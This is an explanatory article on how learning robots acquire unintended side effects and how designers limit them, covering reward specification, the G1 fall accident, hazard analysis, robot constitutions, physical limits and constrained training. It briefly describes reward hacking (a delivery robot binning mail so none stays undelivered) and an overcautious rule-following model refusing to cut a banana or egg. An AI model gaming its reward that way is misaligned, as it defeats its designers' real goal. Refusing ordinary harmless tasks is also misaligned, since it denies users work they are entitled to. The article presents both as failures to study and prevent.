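# Preventing unintended behaviours in learning robots

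## What an unintended behaviour is and how a learning robot acquires it

A learning robot's movements come from training instead of a program that an engineer wrote step by step. Training produces a policy, the learned rule that turns what the robot senses into its next command. An unintended behaviour is something the robot does under that policy that nobody wanted. It can occur even when the robot does its task perfectly well. Even household machines with simple jobs can behave in unintended ways. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2021) describes a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, spreading the mess through the house.

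Most robots now at work repeat a single job, such as spray-painting cars. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts the number of industrial robots in use at around 5 million. Humanoid shipments are far smaller but growing fast, from about 2,500 in 2024 to a projected 82,000 in 2026, and general-purpose AI models have begun to run robots. Even a small error rate adds up in a machine that moves all day. In the same paper's example, a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 movements. How many of those mistakes matter depends on what is near the robot.

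A robot arm must carry a cup of water across a table, past a vase and an open laptop. The arm may fail by dropping the cup. It may also deliver the cup upright and on time but knock the vase to the floor or drip water on the keyboard along the way. If the designer asked only for the cup to reach the far end, the arm has still done what was asked.

### How training produces a policy

Engineers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the robot can take, the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. For the arm, a state might include its joint angles and the cup's position, and an action would be a small change in those angles. The reward function might give 10 points when the cup arrives and subtract 1 for every second before that.

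Real systems follow the same scheme with longer lists. *KungfuAthleteBot* (Lei, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained the Unitree G1, a humanoid about 1.3 metres tall, to perform martial arts. The state consists of the robot's joint positions and velocities, the rotation of its body, its previous command and the pose it has to copy. The action sets targets for 29 joints, and a physics simulator supplies the transitions. The state includes no camera images, so the policy cannot respond to anything that only a camera would reveal.

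In reinforcement learning the robot, usually a simulated one at first, tries actions and collects rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that the expected total rises. Write r₀, r₁, r₂ for the rewards at successive steps, and γ for a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The quantity to maximise is then

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where π is the policy and E the average over everything that chance may bring. An event that leaves this sum unchanged has no influence on what the robot learns.

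Imitation learning uses no reward. A person performs the task, often by steering the robot, while engineers record what the robot senses and the command that follows. Training then makes the policy reproduce those commands in similar situations. Developers train most vision-language-action (VLA) models this way. These are large neural networks that take camera images and a verbal instruction and output robot commands. Many projects combine imitation with reinforcement learning. Lei and colleagues, for example, take the motion from videos and use reinforcement learning to make a robot follow it. The designer's rewards, constraints, demonstrations and instructions together form the specification, which is the only statement the robot has of what people want from it.

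### Side effects and their neighbours

Saisubramanian and colleagues define negative side effects as "undesired effects of an agent's actions" that occur in addition to the intended ones when the agent works in the open world. They attribute these effects to actions that affect aspects of the environment the agent's model and objective do not cover. For robots, it is useful to narrow the definition slightly to undesired effects on the robot's surroundings that the specification does not mention. The broken vase and the wet keyboard both fit this definition.

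Reward hacking is a different failure, in which the robot scores well without doing what the designer wanted. The section *Social Impact* in David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook illustrates side effects and reward hacking with a delivery robot. Spilling coffee on the carpet during a delivery is a side effect. Putting all the mail in the garbage, so that no undelivered mail remains, is reward hacking. The distinction matters in practice because anyone who checks on the mail will discover the hack but not the stained carpet.

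Faults are also a separate category. If the arm's camera misjudges the vase's position by ten centimetres, or a joint brake fails, the specification may have been complete, and it is the perception software or the hardware that needs repair. Saisubramanian and colleagues exclude system failures and deliberate attacks, but the boundary is less clear than this exclusion suggests. One of their own examples is a vacuum cleaner in South Korea that mistook the hair of a woman asleep on the floor for dust and caught it. This was a perception error, but it also happened because the design did not account for a sleeping person.

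Harm that a robot is told to cause is the easiest case to distinguish from unintended behaviour. If a person tells the arm to push the vase off the table, the breakage is part of the specification, and the open question is whether the robot should refuse.

A robot can have the right goal and still cause side effects. Self-driving cars in Boston had instructions not to hit obstacles, as intended, but they stopped in front of seagulls that would not move. The cars lacked the information that edging forward startles the birds until engineers added it.

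### Why an omission amounts to indifference

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, introduced the field to the example of a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way. The example illustrates side effects, one of the paper's five research problems for learning systems. The other four are reward hacking, scalable human oversight, safe exploration and changes between training and use. The paper attributes side effects to objectives that cover only one part of a large environment and so implicitly express indifference to the rest.

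Suppose the state consists of x, which covers the arm and the cup, and v, which covers the vase, and that the reward depends only on x and the action. As long as hitting the vase does not slow the arm or upset the cup, a given path has the same expected total reward whether or not the vase breaks. If two paths tie, which is rare, the choice between them is arbitrary and the vase survives only by luck. Suppose instead that the straight path, which hits the vase, takes four seconds and the detour takes five. With 10 points for delivery, 1 point lost per second and no discounting, the straight path scores 6 and the detour 5. Reinforcement learning that works correctly will find the straight path, and would do so even if that path were only a hundredth of a second faster.

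A penalty for breaking the vase makes the arm take the detour only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose the arm breaks the vase on one in five trips along the straight path, and the designer subtracts c points each time. The straight path then scores 6 − 0.2c on average, so the detour scores higher only when c exceeds 5. If c is 4, the fully trained arm still takes the straight path and breaks a vase on about one trip in five.

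Experiments also show that what a robot learns depends on what its reward includes. When Lei and colleagues removed the term for body height from their reward, the simulated humanoid still followed part of its martial-arts routine but no longer learned to get up after a fall. The designers noticed at once because they wanted the humanoid to get up and were measuring whether it did, whereas nobody measures what happens to the vase.

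An object can also be missing from the state instead of the reward. If the arm has no sensor that detects the vase, even a large penalty cannot teach it to steer around the vase wherever it stands. At best, the policy can choose a path that is safe on average over the vase positions that occurred in training. Conversely, Saisubramanian and colleagues note that a robot may detect a scratch it has made on a wall but have no information that the scratch is unwelcome.

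### Why nobody can list everything in advance

*Social Impact* argues that designers cannot list everything a robot must not do, because there are too many ways to go wrong to specify them for each task. In its examples, the delivery robot should not run over cats, but outdoors it may be unable to avoid running over ants. A usable list would therefore also need exceptions and relative weights, and each of these can be wrong.

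Unintended effects can also arise from combinations of things that are harmless separately. Water spilled on a bare wooden table can be wiped up, but water spilled on a laptop can damage it. Ten objects on a table make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, and a pair may be harmless at one speed but not at another. AI researchers have long had names for the underlying difficulties. The qualification problem is that nobody can state all the conditions under which an action has its usual result, and the ramification problem is that nobody can state all its indirect consequences. Saisubramanian and colleagues cite both as reasons why models of the open world stay incomplete however much effort goes into them. Simulators are incomplete too, since people also build them.

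Even a designer with unlimited patience would face two further obstacles. Robots end up in places unlike those where engineers trained and tested them, and people differ in what they mind. The problem with the vacuum cleaner and the sleeper's hair emerged only after the machines were in use in Asia. A development team in a country where few people lie on the floor could have tested for years without encountering it.

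Lists are still useful. Saisubramanian and colleagues accept that designers can anticipate some side effects and deal with them before deployment. The argument is against assuming a list is complete.

### What demonstrations leave out

Imitation learning has this problem too. People who demonstrate a task avoid vases without being told to, but their demonstrations show this only when a vase is present. Suppose an operator records two hundred deliveries of the cup on a cleared table. Every recording shows a straight, level movement, so the policy is trained on no case in which the arm had to go around something. If someone then puts a vase in the path, the network will still output a command, but nothing in its training determines whether that command will avoid the vase. A VLA model may have learned from pictures and text that vases are fragile, but that knowledge helps only if training has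 connected it to the movement of the arm, and demonstrations on empty tables don't make that connection.

Research on falling robots documents examples of such gaps. Lei and colleagues observe that a video of an athlete ends when the motion ends, so a policy that copies it faithfully learns nothing about what to do after losing balance. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations*, had the reverse problem, because the person fell in all five of their human demonstrations. They warn that a robot trained on these alone would treat any minor stumble as a full fall.

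Both teams added the missing cases to their training. Xu and colleagues spliced the start of a fall onto a later stage of getting up, where the body was at about the same height, which produced examples of a robot that stumbles and stays on its feet. Lei and colleagues let a limp simulated robot drop under gravity to generate fallen poses, then added a reward that switches on when the robot's shoulders are far from their target height. These repairs worked because the researchers knew what was missing, but neither the spliced falls nor the limp drops included a person standing next to the robot.

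### The G1 accident

In footage that circulated in February 2026, a Unitree G1 loses its balance while performing for a crowd in China. A man who appears to be the operator tries to catch the robot, but it hits the ground with its limbs thrashing and strikes him in the nose, according to Landymore's *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose*. He is later seen squatting with a nosebleed.

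The widely repeated explanation comes from a post of 18 February by Eren Chen, who says he works for Booster Robotics, a competing maker of humanoids. According to Chen, reinforcement learning had trained the robot "to do whatever it takes to stand up after a fall", and it kicked while trying to stand. Chen also mentioned a possible fracture. His account is an outsider's interpretation, and the video cannot confirm it.

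Published research makes the explanation plausible. He, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots*, trained a G1 to stand up in two stages and published the reward terms. The first stage rewards head and body height, an upright torso and standing on the feet. It penalises excessive torque, energy use and joints beyond their limits. No term concerns nearby people or objects. The resulting motion took less than a second, and the team judged it unsafe and slowed it to eight seconds before training the policy for the real robot. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) describes a reward that penalises undesired contacts and contacts near terrain edges, but none of the terms it names refers to bystanders.

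Other evidence counts against Chen's explanation. The get-up routine that Unitree ships with the G1 is hand-crafted, according to He and colleagues, and plays back a fixed sequence of joint positions, according to Xu and colleagues, who tested it. If the robot in the video was running that routine, no reward for standing up shaped its movements. Unitree may have changed the software since those tests, or the performers may have installed their own. Conceivably, the robot was not running a get-up routine at all. A policy that copies choreography would keep issuing commands after a fall, in a position its training never covered, and the resulting movements could look much like thrashing.

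If the robot's software resembled the published kinds, then on any of these accounts neither its inputs nor its objective included the man. The policy of He and colleagues receives only the robot's own tilt, rotation and joint readings, and a fixed sequence of joint positions takes no account of bystanders. *Test-Time Motion Steering for Perceptive Humanoid Fall Recovery* (2026) reports a controlled version of the same failure, with a wall in place of the man. A G1 getting up without vision rotated into the wall and hit it. With a depth camera and a preferred direction of movement supplied from outside, the robot recovered in all five trials near a wall. Five trials are few, but the experiment separates two ingredients, since the camera provides the wall's position and the guidance provides the preference for turning away from it.

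Recovery is getting faster. Lei and colleagues report an average of 0.69 seconds, compared with 6.7 seconds for the policy of He and colleagues. Lei and colleagues warn that an aggressive return to standing increases the risk to people and objects nearby, and they did not reward speed directly. But their table comparing seven recovery methods gives recovery times for six and has no column for what the robot hits while getting up.

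### Which properties decide the remedy

The cases of the injured man, the vase and the smeared carpet need to be handled differently. Saisubramanian and colleagues sort side effects by seven properties, which the cup, the vase and the laptop can illustrate.

| Property | Possible values | Illustration at the table |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | A drop on the wood; broken glass in someone's hand |
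| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | A puddle; a shattered vase |
| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | A free path exists; objects block every path |
| Frequency | Common or rare | A drip on every trip; a spill when someone bumps the table |
| Stochasticity | Deterministic or probabilistic | The path always strikes the vase; it does so one time in five |
| Observability | Full, partial or none | The vase is in view; half hidden; outside the camera's field |
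| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or does not | The collision knocks the cup away; the cup arrives anyway |

The choice of remedy depends mostly on how severe the effect is. For safety-critical effects, Saisubramanian and colleagues expect designers to rework the model or the reward and repeat extensive testing, probably with the robot out of service. For effects that are significant but not safety-critical, a designer can keep the existing reward and add a penalty, perhaps one learned from people's reactions, while the robot keeps working. This takes less work and preserves whatever confidence designers gained from earlier tests. It is unsuitable for a robot that may kick someone in the face, particularly if the method reduces side effects only when this doesn't interfere with the task.

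There is a trade-off to settle only when the robot can't avoid the risk. If the arm can take a path that doesn't endanger the laptop, it should, even if that takes a second or so longer. If every path carries some risk, somebody has to decide how much delay or risk is acceptable, which depends on the owner's tolerance. Some methods make the robot stop in that situation, which is sensible when it is carrying a cup of water but less so when it has to finish its task.

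A side effect can go unnoticed if the robot still completes its task, because the success rate does not reflect it. Most of the research therefore concerns side effects of this kind, rather than those that make the task fail and so lower the success rate.

How often a side effect occurs and whether it is stochastic affect detection more than the form of the remedy. One weakness in the literature is that eight of the ten methods Saisubramanian and colleagues compare address side effects that are certain to follow from an action. Physical robots slip, and cups slosh by varying amounts, so results from those methods may transfer poorly to an arm that breaks a vase on one trip in five.

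What the robot can observe limits what it can learn. If a person reports each side effect, the robot may only need to sense the conditions that lead to it. A robot that must recognise side effects by itself needs much broader knowledge of the world. For a robot whose state contains only the features of its own task, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein have proposed leaving the policy unchanged and having a person make small changes to the surroundings, such as moving the laptop on the table before the arm starts.

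## Before training: listing hazards and limiting what the robot can do

Before training a robot, designers can list the harms they foresee and remove some of the robot's means of doing harm. Removing these means also protects against hazards missing from the list. For example, an arm that cannot reach a shelf cannot break the objects on it, even if nobody listed that hazard.

### Asking how each command could go wrong

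A list of hazards starts with the task and what the robot is allowed to change while doing it. For example, a robot arm that has to move a cup to the far end of a table may change the cup's position and its own joint angles. Everything else should stay as it was, including the amount of water in the cup. The list of permitted changes is much shorter than a list of forbidden ones, but it doesn't show how a forbidden change might happen.

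System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a method for finding causes of harm in the commands that one part of a system sends to another, as well as in parts that break. It suits robots because a robot can knock over a vase even when its hardware works perfectly.

Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, such as an injured person, a broken vase or a ruined laptop. They then draw a diagram of who controls what. In this case, a person instructs the policy, the policy commands the joints and the gripper, and the camera and joint sensors send back data. For each command, the analysts ask what happens if the controller fails to give it, gives it when it should not, gives it too early or too late, or continues it too long or stops it too soon.

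| Command | Given when it does harm | Too early or too late | Too long or cut short | Not given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the cup along the table | The path runs through the vase | The arm sets off before the gripper has closed, and the cup tips over | The arm overshoots and pushes the cup into the laptop | The cup hangs over the keyboard and drips |
| Turn the wrist to level the cup | The wrist tips the cup above the laptop | The correction lags behind the arm, and water slops out | The wrist turns past level | The arm's own rotation tilts the cup |
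| Open the gripper | The cup drops from a height | The gripper opens just before the cup touches the table | The gripper opens halfway and drags the cup back with it | The arm withdraws with the cup still in its grip |
| Stop | A hard stop throws water onto the keyboard | The arm has already hit the vase | The arm starts again while a hand is still in the way | The arm drives on into the hand |

The hazard in the last row is easy to overlook because stopping is the usual response to danger. An arm that stops hard while holding a full cup above a laptop may spill the drink onto it. The designer could keep the cup's path away from the laptop, or require gentle braking above it and accept a longer stopping distance.

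The final step is to ask why the controller might behave as the table describes. A stop may come too late because the cup hides the vase from the camera, because the network takes too long to process an image, or because the robot never trained with a vase present. Each cause leads to a different requirement, such as a second camera, a maximum delay or more varied training data.

Asking the same questions would have revealed the hazard in the G1 accident, because anyone who asks when a get-up command could do harm will soon think of a bystander within reach of the robot's legs.

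STPA takes a lot of work because whether each of the table's 16 entries is dangerous depends on circumstances. Four yes-or-no facts (is the cup full, is the vase near the path, is the laptop open, is a person within reach) make 16 situations, so there are 256 combinations to consider. STPA is also harder to apply to learned policies. A VLA model may output small joint movements many times a second, and no single output amounts to "open the gripper above the laptop". Analysts can still use STPA to set requirements for the movement as a whole, but other parts of the system then have to enforce them.

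### What language models add to the list

People who analyse hazards tend to miss those they have never come across. Language models are trained on descriptions of many accidents, so Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind used them to generate descriptions of hazards in bulk. Their paper *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced ASIMOV, a collection of questions about whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation.

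Some of the questions start from ordinary pictures of homes and offices, taken by robots or by people wearing cameras. A vision-language model, which handles images as well as text, proposes a change that makes the scene more dangerous, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator draws the change. The vision-language model then invents several contexts for the new picture and, for each, instructions with good, neutral or bad consequences. Context matters because it can determine whether an instruction is right or wrong. For example, grasping a chainsaw may be sensible for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the dining table.

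Other questions come from 338,265 injuries that American emergency departments recorded in 2023. A model rewrites each case from the point of view of the injured person or someone nearby and adds actions that would make the injury more or less likely. A third group consists of dilemmas, some from science fiction. The collection has almost three million instructions, but people labelled only 1,140 of them, all in the part used for evaluation.

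A designer could apply the picture method to a photograph of the table. The model might add a power strip under the laptop or a toddler reaching for the cup, and either would be reasonable to include in the STPA table.

### Robot constitutions

Along with the questions, the model writes rules that would prevent the bad outcomes. Sermanet and colleagues assemble these into a "robot constitution", a list of plain-language rules placed before every request to the model that controls or checks the robot. One procedure adds a rule only if the list does not already cover it and it creates no ethical conflict. In another, a model invents a situation in which a rule gives the wrong answer, amends the rule to deal with it, and repeats. For example, Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human being, would stop a robot surgeon from operating, so the amended law requires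 the robot to minimise harm.

To test a constitution, the researchers gave the model Gemini 1.5 Pro a situation and an instruction, asked whether the instruction violated the constitution, and compared the answers with people's labels. Guessing would match the labels about 50% of the time. They then repeated the test after telling the model to swap its ideas of good and bad while still obeying the constitution. This adversarial test shows how much the answers depend on the written rules rather than the model's own judgement.

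| Constitution | Characters | Agreement with people, normal | Agreement, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| "Good person" rule, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% |
| 128 rules from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The paper's headline figure of 84.3% is the average of the two scores in the last row. In normal use, which matters more for side effects, the longest constitution scores only about four percentage points higher than no constitution. Part of that gain may come from the wording of the test, because without a constitution the model was asked the vaguer question of whether the instruction was undesirable. "Do no harm" alone scored 86.3%. So most of the agreement comes from what the model had already learned, and long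 rules mainly help when the model's own values are bad. Even with the best of these scores, the model disagrees with people on about one question in nine.

Amendments can also do damage. Asimov's laws dropped from 85.1% to 81.5% in the normal test after ten rounds.

Written rules leave a lot to interpretation. In a live demonstration, a model refused to let someone cut a banana because a rule protected fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg because it classed the egg as a living thing, and Sermanet and colleagues point out that some people would agree. Another generated rule forbade touching door handles without adult supervision, which would severely limit most robots but might suit a clinic. Rules can also conflict, and the researchers leave detecting these conflicts to future work. They describe their constitutions as research material, unsuitable for deployments that need safety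 guarantees.

For side effects there is a more basic problem. The constitution checks instructions, and "carry the cup to the far end of the table" is a perfectly good instruction. The vase breaks because of the path the policy then takes. One of the generated rules does tell the robot to avoid contact with obstacles in its path, but a sentence cannot steer an arm. Something has to work out where the vase is and how close the elbow will come to it. (Some researchers have language models write constraints for a robot while it runs, which comes up later with spills and breakages.)

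### From words to pictures

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tests how well such knowledge carries over to what a robot sees. Its benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, has 319 written scenarios, 287 short generated videos and 164 images that come with a statement of the robot's limits. One such limit is that the robot can lift 10 kilograms with each arm and must use both for anything heavier. The model has to point at the objects the robot may handle.

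The three largest models in the study, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, recognised the type of danger in written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. When given images and a physical limit, the models in the study broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases, most often when it concerned the shape or type of the gripper. Training helped a robotics version of Gemini, which broke the limits less often than any other model after learning from just 200 examples, with an extra penalty for pointing at forbidden objects.

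In the video test, models had to name the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by up to 0.75 seconds on average. An arm moving at half a metre per second covers almost 40 centimetres in that time, which is more than the distance between most objects on a table.

These scores date from September 2025, and newer models have been released since. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) said its new Gemini Robotics ER 2 followed safety constraints better than any of its earlier robotics models. The company also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe calls to the software that moves the robot, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is unsure.

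Better models will not complete the list, partly because the hazards come from emergency department records, which cover injuries to people and so omit a broken vase or a wet laptop. Few of the patients recorded in 2023 can have encountered a humanoid robot. General models also do worse in specialised workplaces. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other embodied AI, cites a benchmark for scientific laboratories on which their safety performance fell by an average of 32.0% in high-risk situations such as handling chemical reagents. STPA can also miss hazards, because it covers only the losses that somebody named and the commands that somebody drew in the diagram. An analyst using either method cannot know that nothing is missing.

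### Limits on force, speed and reach

Physical limits work without a list of hazards. For example, using a motor too weak to crush a finger prevents that injury regardless of what the policy has learned.

ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. Its first part, last revised in 2025, covers a broad range of physical hazards. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, gives guidance on limiting power and force in robots that work beside people. Jindal and colleagues drew on both when they chose the physical limits for their benchmark.

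A simple model shows how a limit on contact force becomes a limit on speed. Treat the hand that the arm hits as a mass on a spring. The arm's energy of motion relative to the hand goes into compressing the spring, so

½ μv² = F² / 2k, and therefore F = v √(μk).

F is the peak force, v the speed at contact and k the stiffness of the hand and any padding on the arm. The quantity μ is m₁m₂ / (m₁ + m₂), where m₁ and m₂ are the moving masses of the arm and the hand. If the arm has an effective mass of 4 kilograms, the hand a mass of 1 kilogram and the contact a stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre (values chosen for easy arithmetic), then μ is 0.8 kilograms and the peak force at 1 metre per second is 200 newtons. To keep the force at or below 100 newtons, the arm must move at no more than half a metre per second. Soft padding that cuts the stiffness to a quarter would also halve the force, without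 slowing the arm.

A speed that is acceptable in open space can be too high near a surface. A free hand recoils when struck, but a hand lying against a wall or a heavy object cannot, so μ is the full 4 kilograms. At 1 metre per second, the peak force then rises to about 450 newtons, and the motors may keep pressing afterwards.

None of these measures protects the vase. A push of about 2.5 newtons, applied 20 centimetres above the table, tips over a 1-kilogram vase with a base 10 centimetres wide. A limit of 100 newtons, which might protect a hand, is forty times too high. The arm could in principle move gently enough to avoid tipping the vase, but it would be very slow and might struggle to lift the cup.

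Limiting the workspace protects the vase better. The designer marks off a region that the arm must not enter and puts fragile objects inside it. The boundary needs a margin because the arm cannot stop instantly. An arm moving at half a metre per second that takes a tenth of a second to react, then brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, travels another 10 centimetres before it stops. The margin also has to allow for the cup, which sticks out beyond the gripper, and for any water that spills.

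The protection holds whatever the policy outputs, as long as the part that enforces the limit does not depend on the policy and does not fail. Jindal and colleagues mention two engineering standards, ISO 13849-1 and IEC 61508, which grade how reliable a safety function has to be. A language model that agrees with people on nine questions out of ten is not reliable enough to enforce the limit.

Humanoids are harder to limit in this way. An arm bolted to a table can brake and hold still, but a humanoid that loses power falls over. At a public performance, the simplest protection is a cordon that keeps the audience out of reach of a falling robot. A cordon would not have helped the man in the G1 video if he was the operator, since he approached the robot to catch it. Operators would also need to be told to let the robot fall.

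### Rearranging the room

When the robot's reach cannot be changed, it may be possible to change the room instead. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) presents an algorithm for doing this. The robot and its user share only a map of the room and some sample runs. The user also has a list of possible changes, the cost of each, and a limit on the side effects they will tolerate.

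1. The robot computes its best policy for the room as it is and shows the user a few sample runs.
2. The user works out from these what the robot does in each situation and adds up the penalty N for the side effects. If N is within the tolerance, the procedure ends.
3. Otherwise the user scores each change that is still on the list as U = (N before − N after) − cost, on the assumption that the robot goes on behaving as in the sample runs. The change with the highest score goes forward. If leaving the room alone scores highest, the procedure ends.
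4. The robot computes a new policy for the altered room. If its expected reward falls by more than the agreed slack, or it can no longer reach its goal, the user undoes the change. Otherwise the robot provides new sample runs, and the user returns to step 2.
5. Each change gets one trial, always starting from the original room. If none brings the penalty within the tolerance, the user keeps the arrangement with the lowest penalty.

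In the table example, suppose that the risk to the vase carries an average penalty of 1 point per trip and the risk to the laptop a penalty of 2. Moving the laptop inconveniences the user by 0.5 points, so it scores 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Moving the vase inconveniences the user by 0.4 points and scores 0.6. Moving both scores 2.1, so that change comes first. The arm's model contains neither object, so moving them doesn't change its policy or slow it down. But a barrier that forced the arm to detour around the vase would lower the arm's score from 6 to 5, as in the earlier example. That drop exceeds a slack of 0.5, so the user would have to remove the barrier.

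If the user knows the robot's exact policy, the algorithm guarantees that the robot still completes its task within the slack and that the side effects are no worse than in the original room. It does not guarantee that they fall within the tolerance, because every effective change may be missing from the list or have drawbacks that outweigh its benefits.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein tested the method in simulation. In one test, a robot pushed a box across a grid of 15 by 15 squares, where it could dirty a rug or knock over a vase, and the user could choose from 24 changes. The method needed at most five sample runs to find a change that avoided the side effects without altering the robot's policy. To save time, the user can drop whichever of two similar changes is harder to make. Testing only three dissimilar changes worked about as well as testing all 24 and halved the number of trials.

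They compared this with a robot that avoided actions a person had disapproved of. Unless the robot also learned to generalise from the disapproval, it did no better than a robot without feedback, because it often replaced a forbidden action with one that was just as bad. Changing the surroundings has a further advantage when many robots share them. In a simulated road network with up to 300 cars, filling a pothole helped every car that passed, whereas feedback had to reach each car separately.

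The method assumes that the side effects are not safety-critical, that changes to the room leave the robot's start and goal the same, and that someone is able and willing to make those changes. In a survey testing the last assumption, about 74% of 180 respondents said they would put down a protective sheet for a household robot, and about 64% of those said they would pay $10 for it. People may not do what they say in an online survey, and objects they move out of the way, such as laptops, tend to end up back where they were. Someone also has to notice the side effect before changing the room, and a delivery robot working in other people's buildings may have nobody to do either.

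### What European law will require

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) makes parts of this work compulsory for machinery sold in the EU. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. Manufacturers must define the machine's intended use and its reasonably foreseeable misuse, identify the hazards, estimate how severe and how likely the harm is, and decide whether to reduce the risk. They must then start with a safer design, such as a weaker motor, before adding protective devices, and only then rely on warnings to the user.

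Annex III of the Regulation has special requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. Their control systems must not cause the machine to "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space". They must also allow people to correct the machine at all times and record data on safety-related decisions. The manufacturer must be able to show these data to the authorities for a year. The risk assessment must include hazards foreseeable at the time of sale that may arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in the intended way.

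It is less clear which robots this covers, because the Regulation does not define "self-evolving". A robot that goes on learning in the customer's home surely qualifies, but a policy that the manufacturer trains and then freezes does not evolve after the sale. A robot with a frozen policy must still meet the general requirements, including the rule that a machine must not drop or throw what it is holding. Household appliances for domestic use are largely exempt because other EU law covers them, so the robot vacuum cleaners of the previous section are probably exempt. There may be disputes over whether a humanoid that does housework counts as a household appliance.

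The wording also provides little protection for the vase. An arm that knocks it over while moving across the table is still doing its task within its movement space. Annex III defines a hazard as "a potential source of injury or damage to health", which covers the broken glass but not the loss of the vase, although the Regulation's stated aims include protecting property "where appropriate".

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removes machinery from the products directly subject to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into Annex III of the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards for these requirements exist under the machinery rules, manufacturers may rely on those made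 for the AI Act. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. For the first year and a half that the machinery rules apply, robot makers will probably work with the present wording on task and movement space.

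## Penalties and constraints during training

Keeping the arm out of part of the workspace works only if it can do its job without going there. If the cup has to pass close to the vase, designers can make the hazard part of training instead. They can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever something bad happens, or they can leave the reward alone and set a limit on how often it may happen. Either way they need a cost, a number that records the harm at each step, such as 1 when the arm hits the vase and 0 otherwise. Both methods therefore cover only hazards that somebody has thought of and can detect during training. (Penalties can also come from people's reactions, which a later section covers.)

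### A price or a limit

With a penalty, training maximises

J(π) − w C(π),

where J(π) is the expected total reward under the policy π, as before, and C(π) is the expected total cost. The designer chooses the weight w beforehand. It acts as a price, the number of points that one collision costs.

With a limit, the task becomes a constrained Markov decision process, which is an MDP with one or more costs and a limit d on each. Training then has to

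maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

Suppose the arm can take two routes. The short route earns 10 points and causes 0.30 collisions per trip on average. The long route earns 8 points and causes 0.05. The designer wants no more than 0.10.

With a weight of 5, the arm still takes the short route, even though one collision cancels half the reward for a trip. The short route scores 10 − 5 × 0.30 = 8.5, while the long route scores 8 − 5 × 0.05 = 7.75. The two tie at a weight of 8, and the long route scores higher only above that. In practice, nobody knows the rewards and collision rates of both routes before training, so designers have to find the weight by trial and error, and they may have to find it again whenever the reward changes. If the short route earned 12 points, for example, the weight would have to exceed 16. The limit would still be 0.10, because it applies to collisions, not points.

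The best policy within the limit takes the short route one time in five and the long route otherwise. It causes an average of 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10 collisions per trip and earns 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 8 = 8.4 points. Over a thousand trips, the arm causes 100 collisions, twice as many as on the long route alone, and gains only 0.4 extra points per trip. A limit on the average thus permits some of the collisions that the designer wanted to prevent, and an arm that maximises reward will use up the whole allowance. A limit of 0.05 would rule out the short route, and a limit of zero would rule out both routes.

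### Adjusting the weight during training

The usual way to train under a limit is to turn it back into a penalty and let the algorithm adjust the weight. This is Lagrangian training, and the adjustable weight λ is the Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm looks for a solution to

min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of [ J(π) − λ (C(π) − d) ].

It alternates between improving the policy at the current weight and updating the weight:

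λ ← max(0, λ + α (C(π) − d)).

The step size α sets how fast the weight changes. The weight rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls when the cost is below it.

In the example, suppose λ starts at 0, α is 10 and the arm always takes the better route at the current weight. The short route exceeds the limit by 0.20, so the weight rises by 2 each round and reaches 8 after four rounds. The routes tie at that weight, and if the arm takes the short route once more, the weight rises to 10. The arm then switches to the long route, which is 0.05 below the limit, and the weight falls by 0.5 each round until it returns to 8. This cycle of one round on the short route and four on the long then repeats. Averaged over the cycle, collisions match the limit exactly. But the designer keeps the policy from a single round, and if training stops on a short-route round, the finished arm takes the short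 route every time.

Simulated robots can overshoot and undershoot a safety limit during training. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and limited the time it could spend outside a narrower safe area. Lagrangian training, which adjusts the weight of the penalty for leaving the safe area, roughly kept to the limit until about the 350th round. The robot then learned to run, and its time outside the area rose faster than the weight. Fixed penalties did worse: with a weight of 1 the robot spent far too much time outside the area, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

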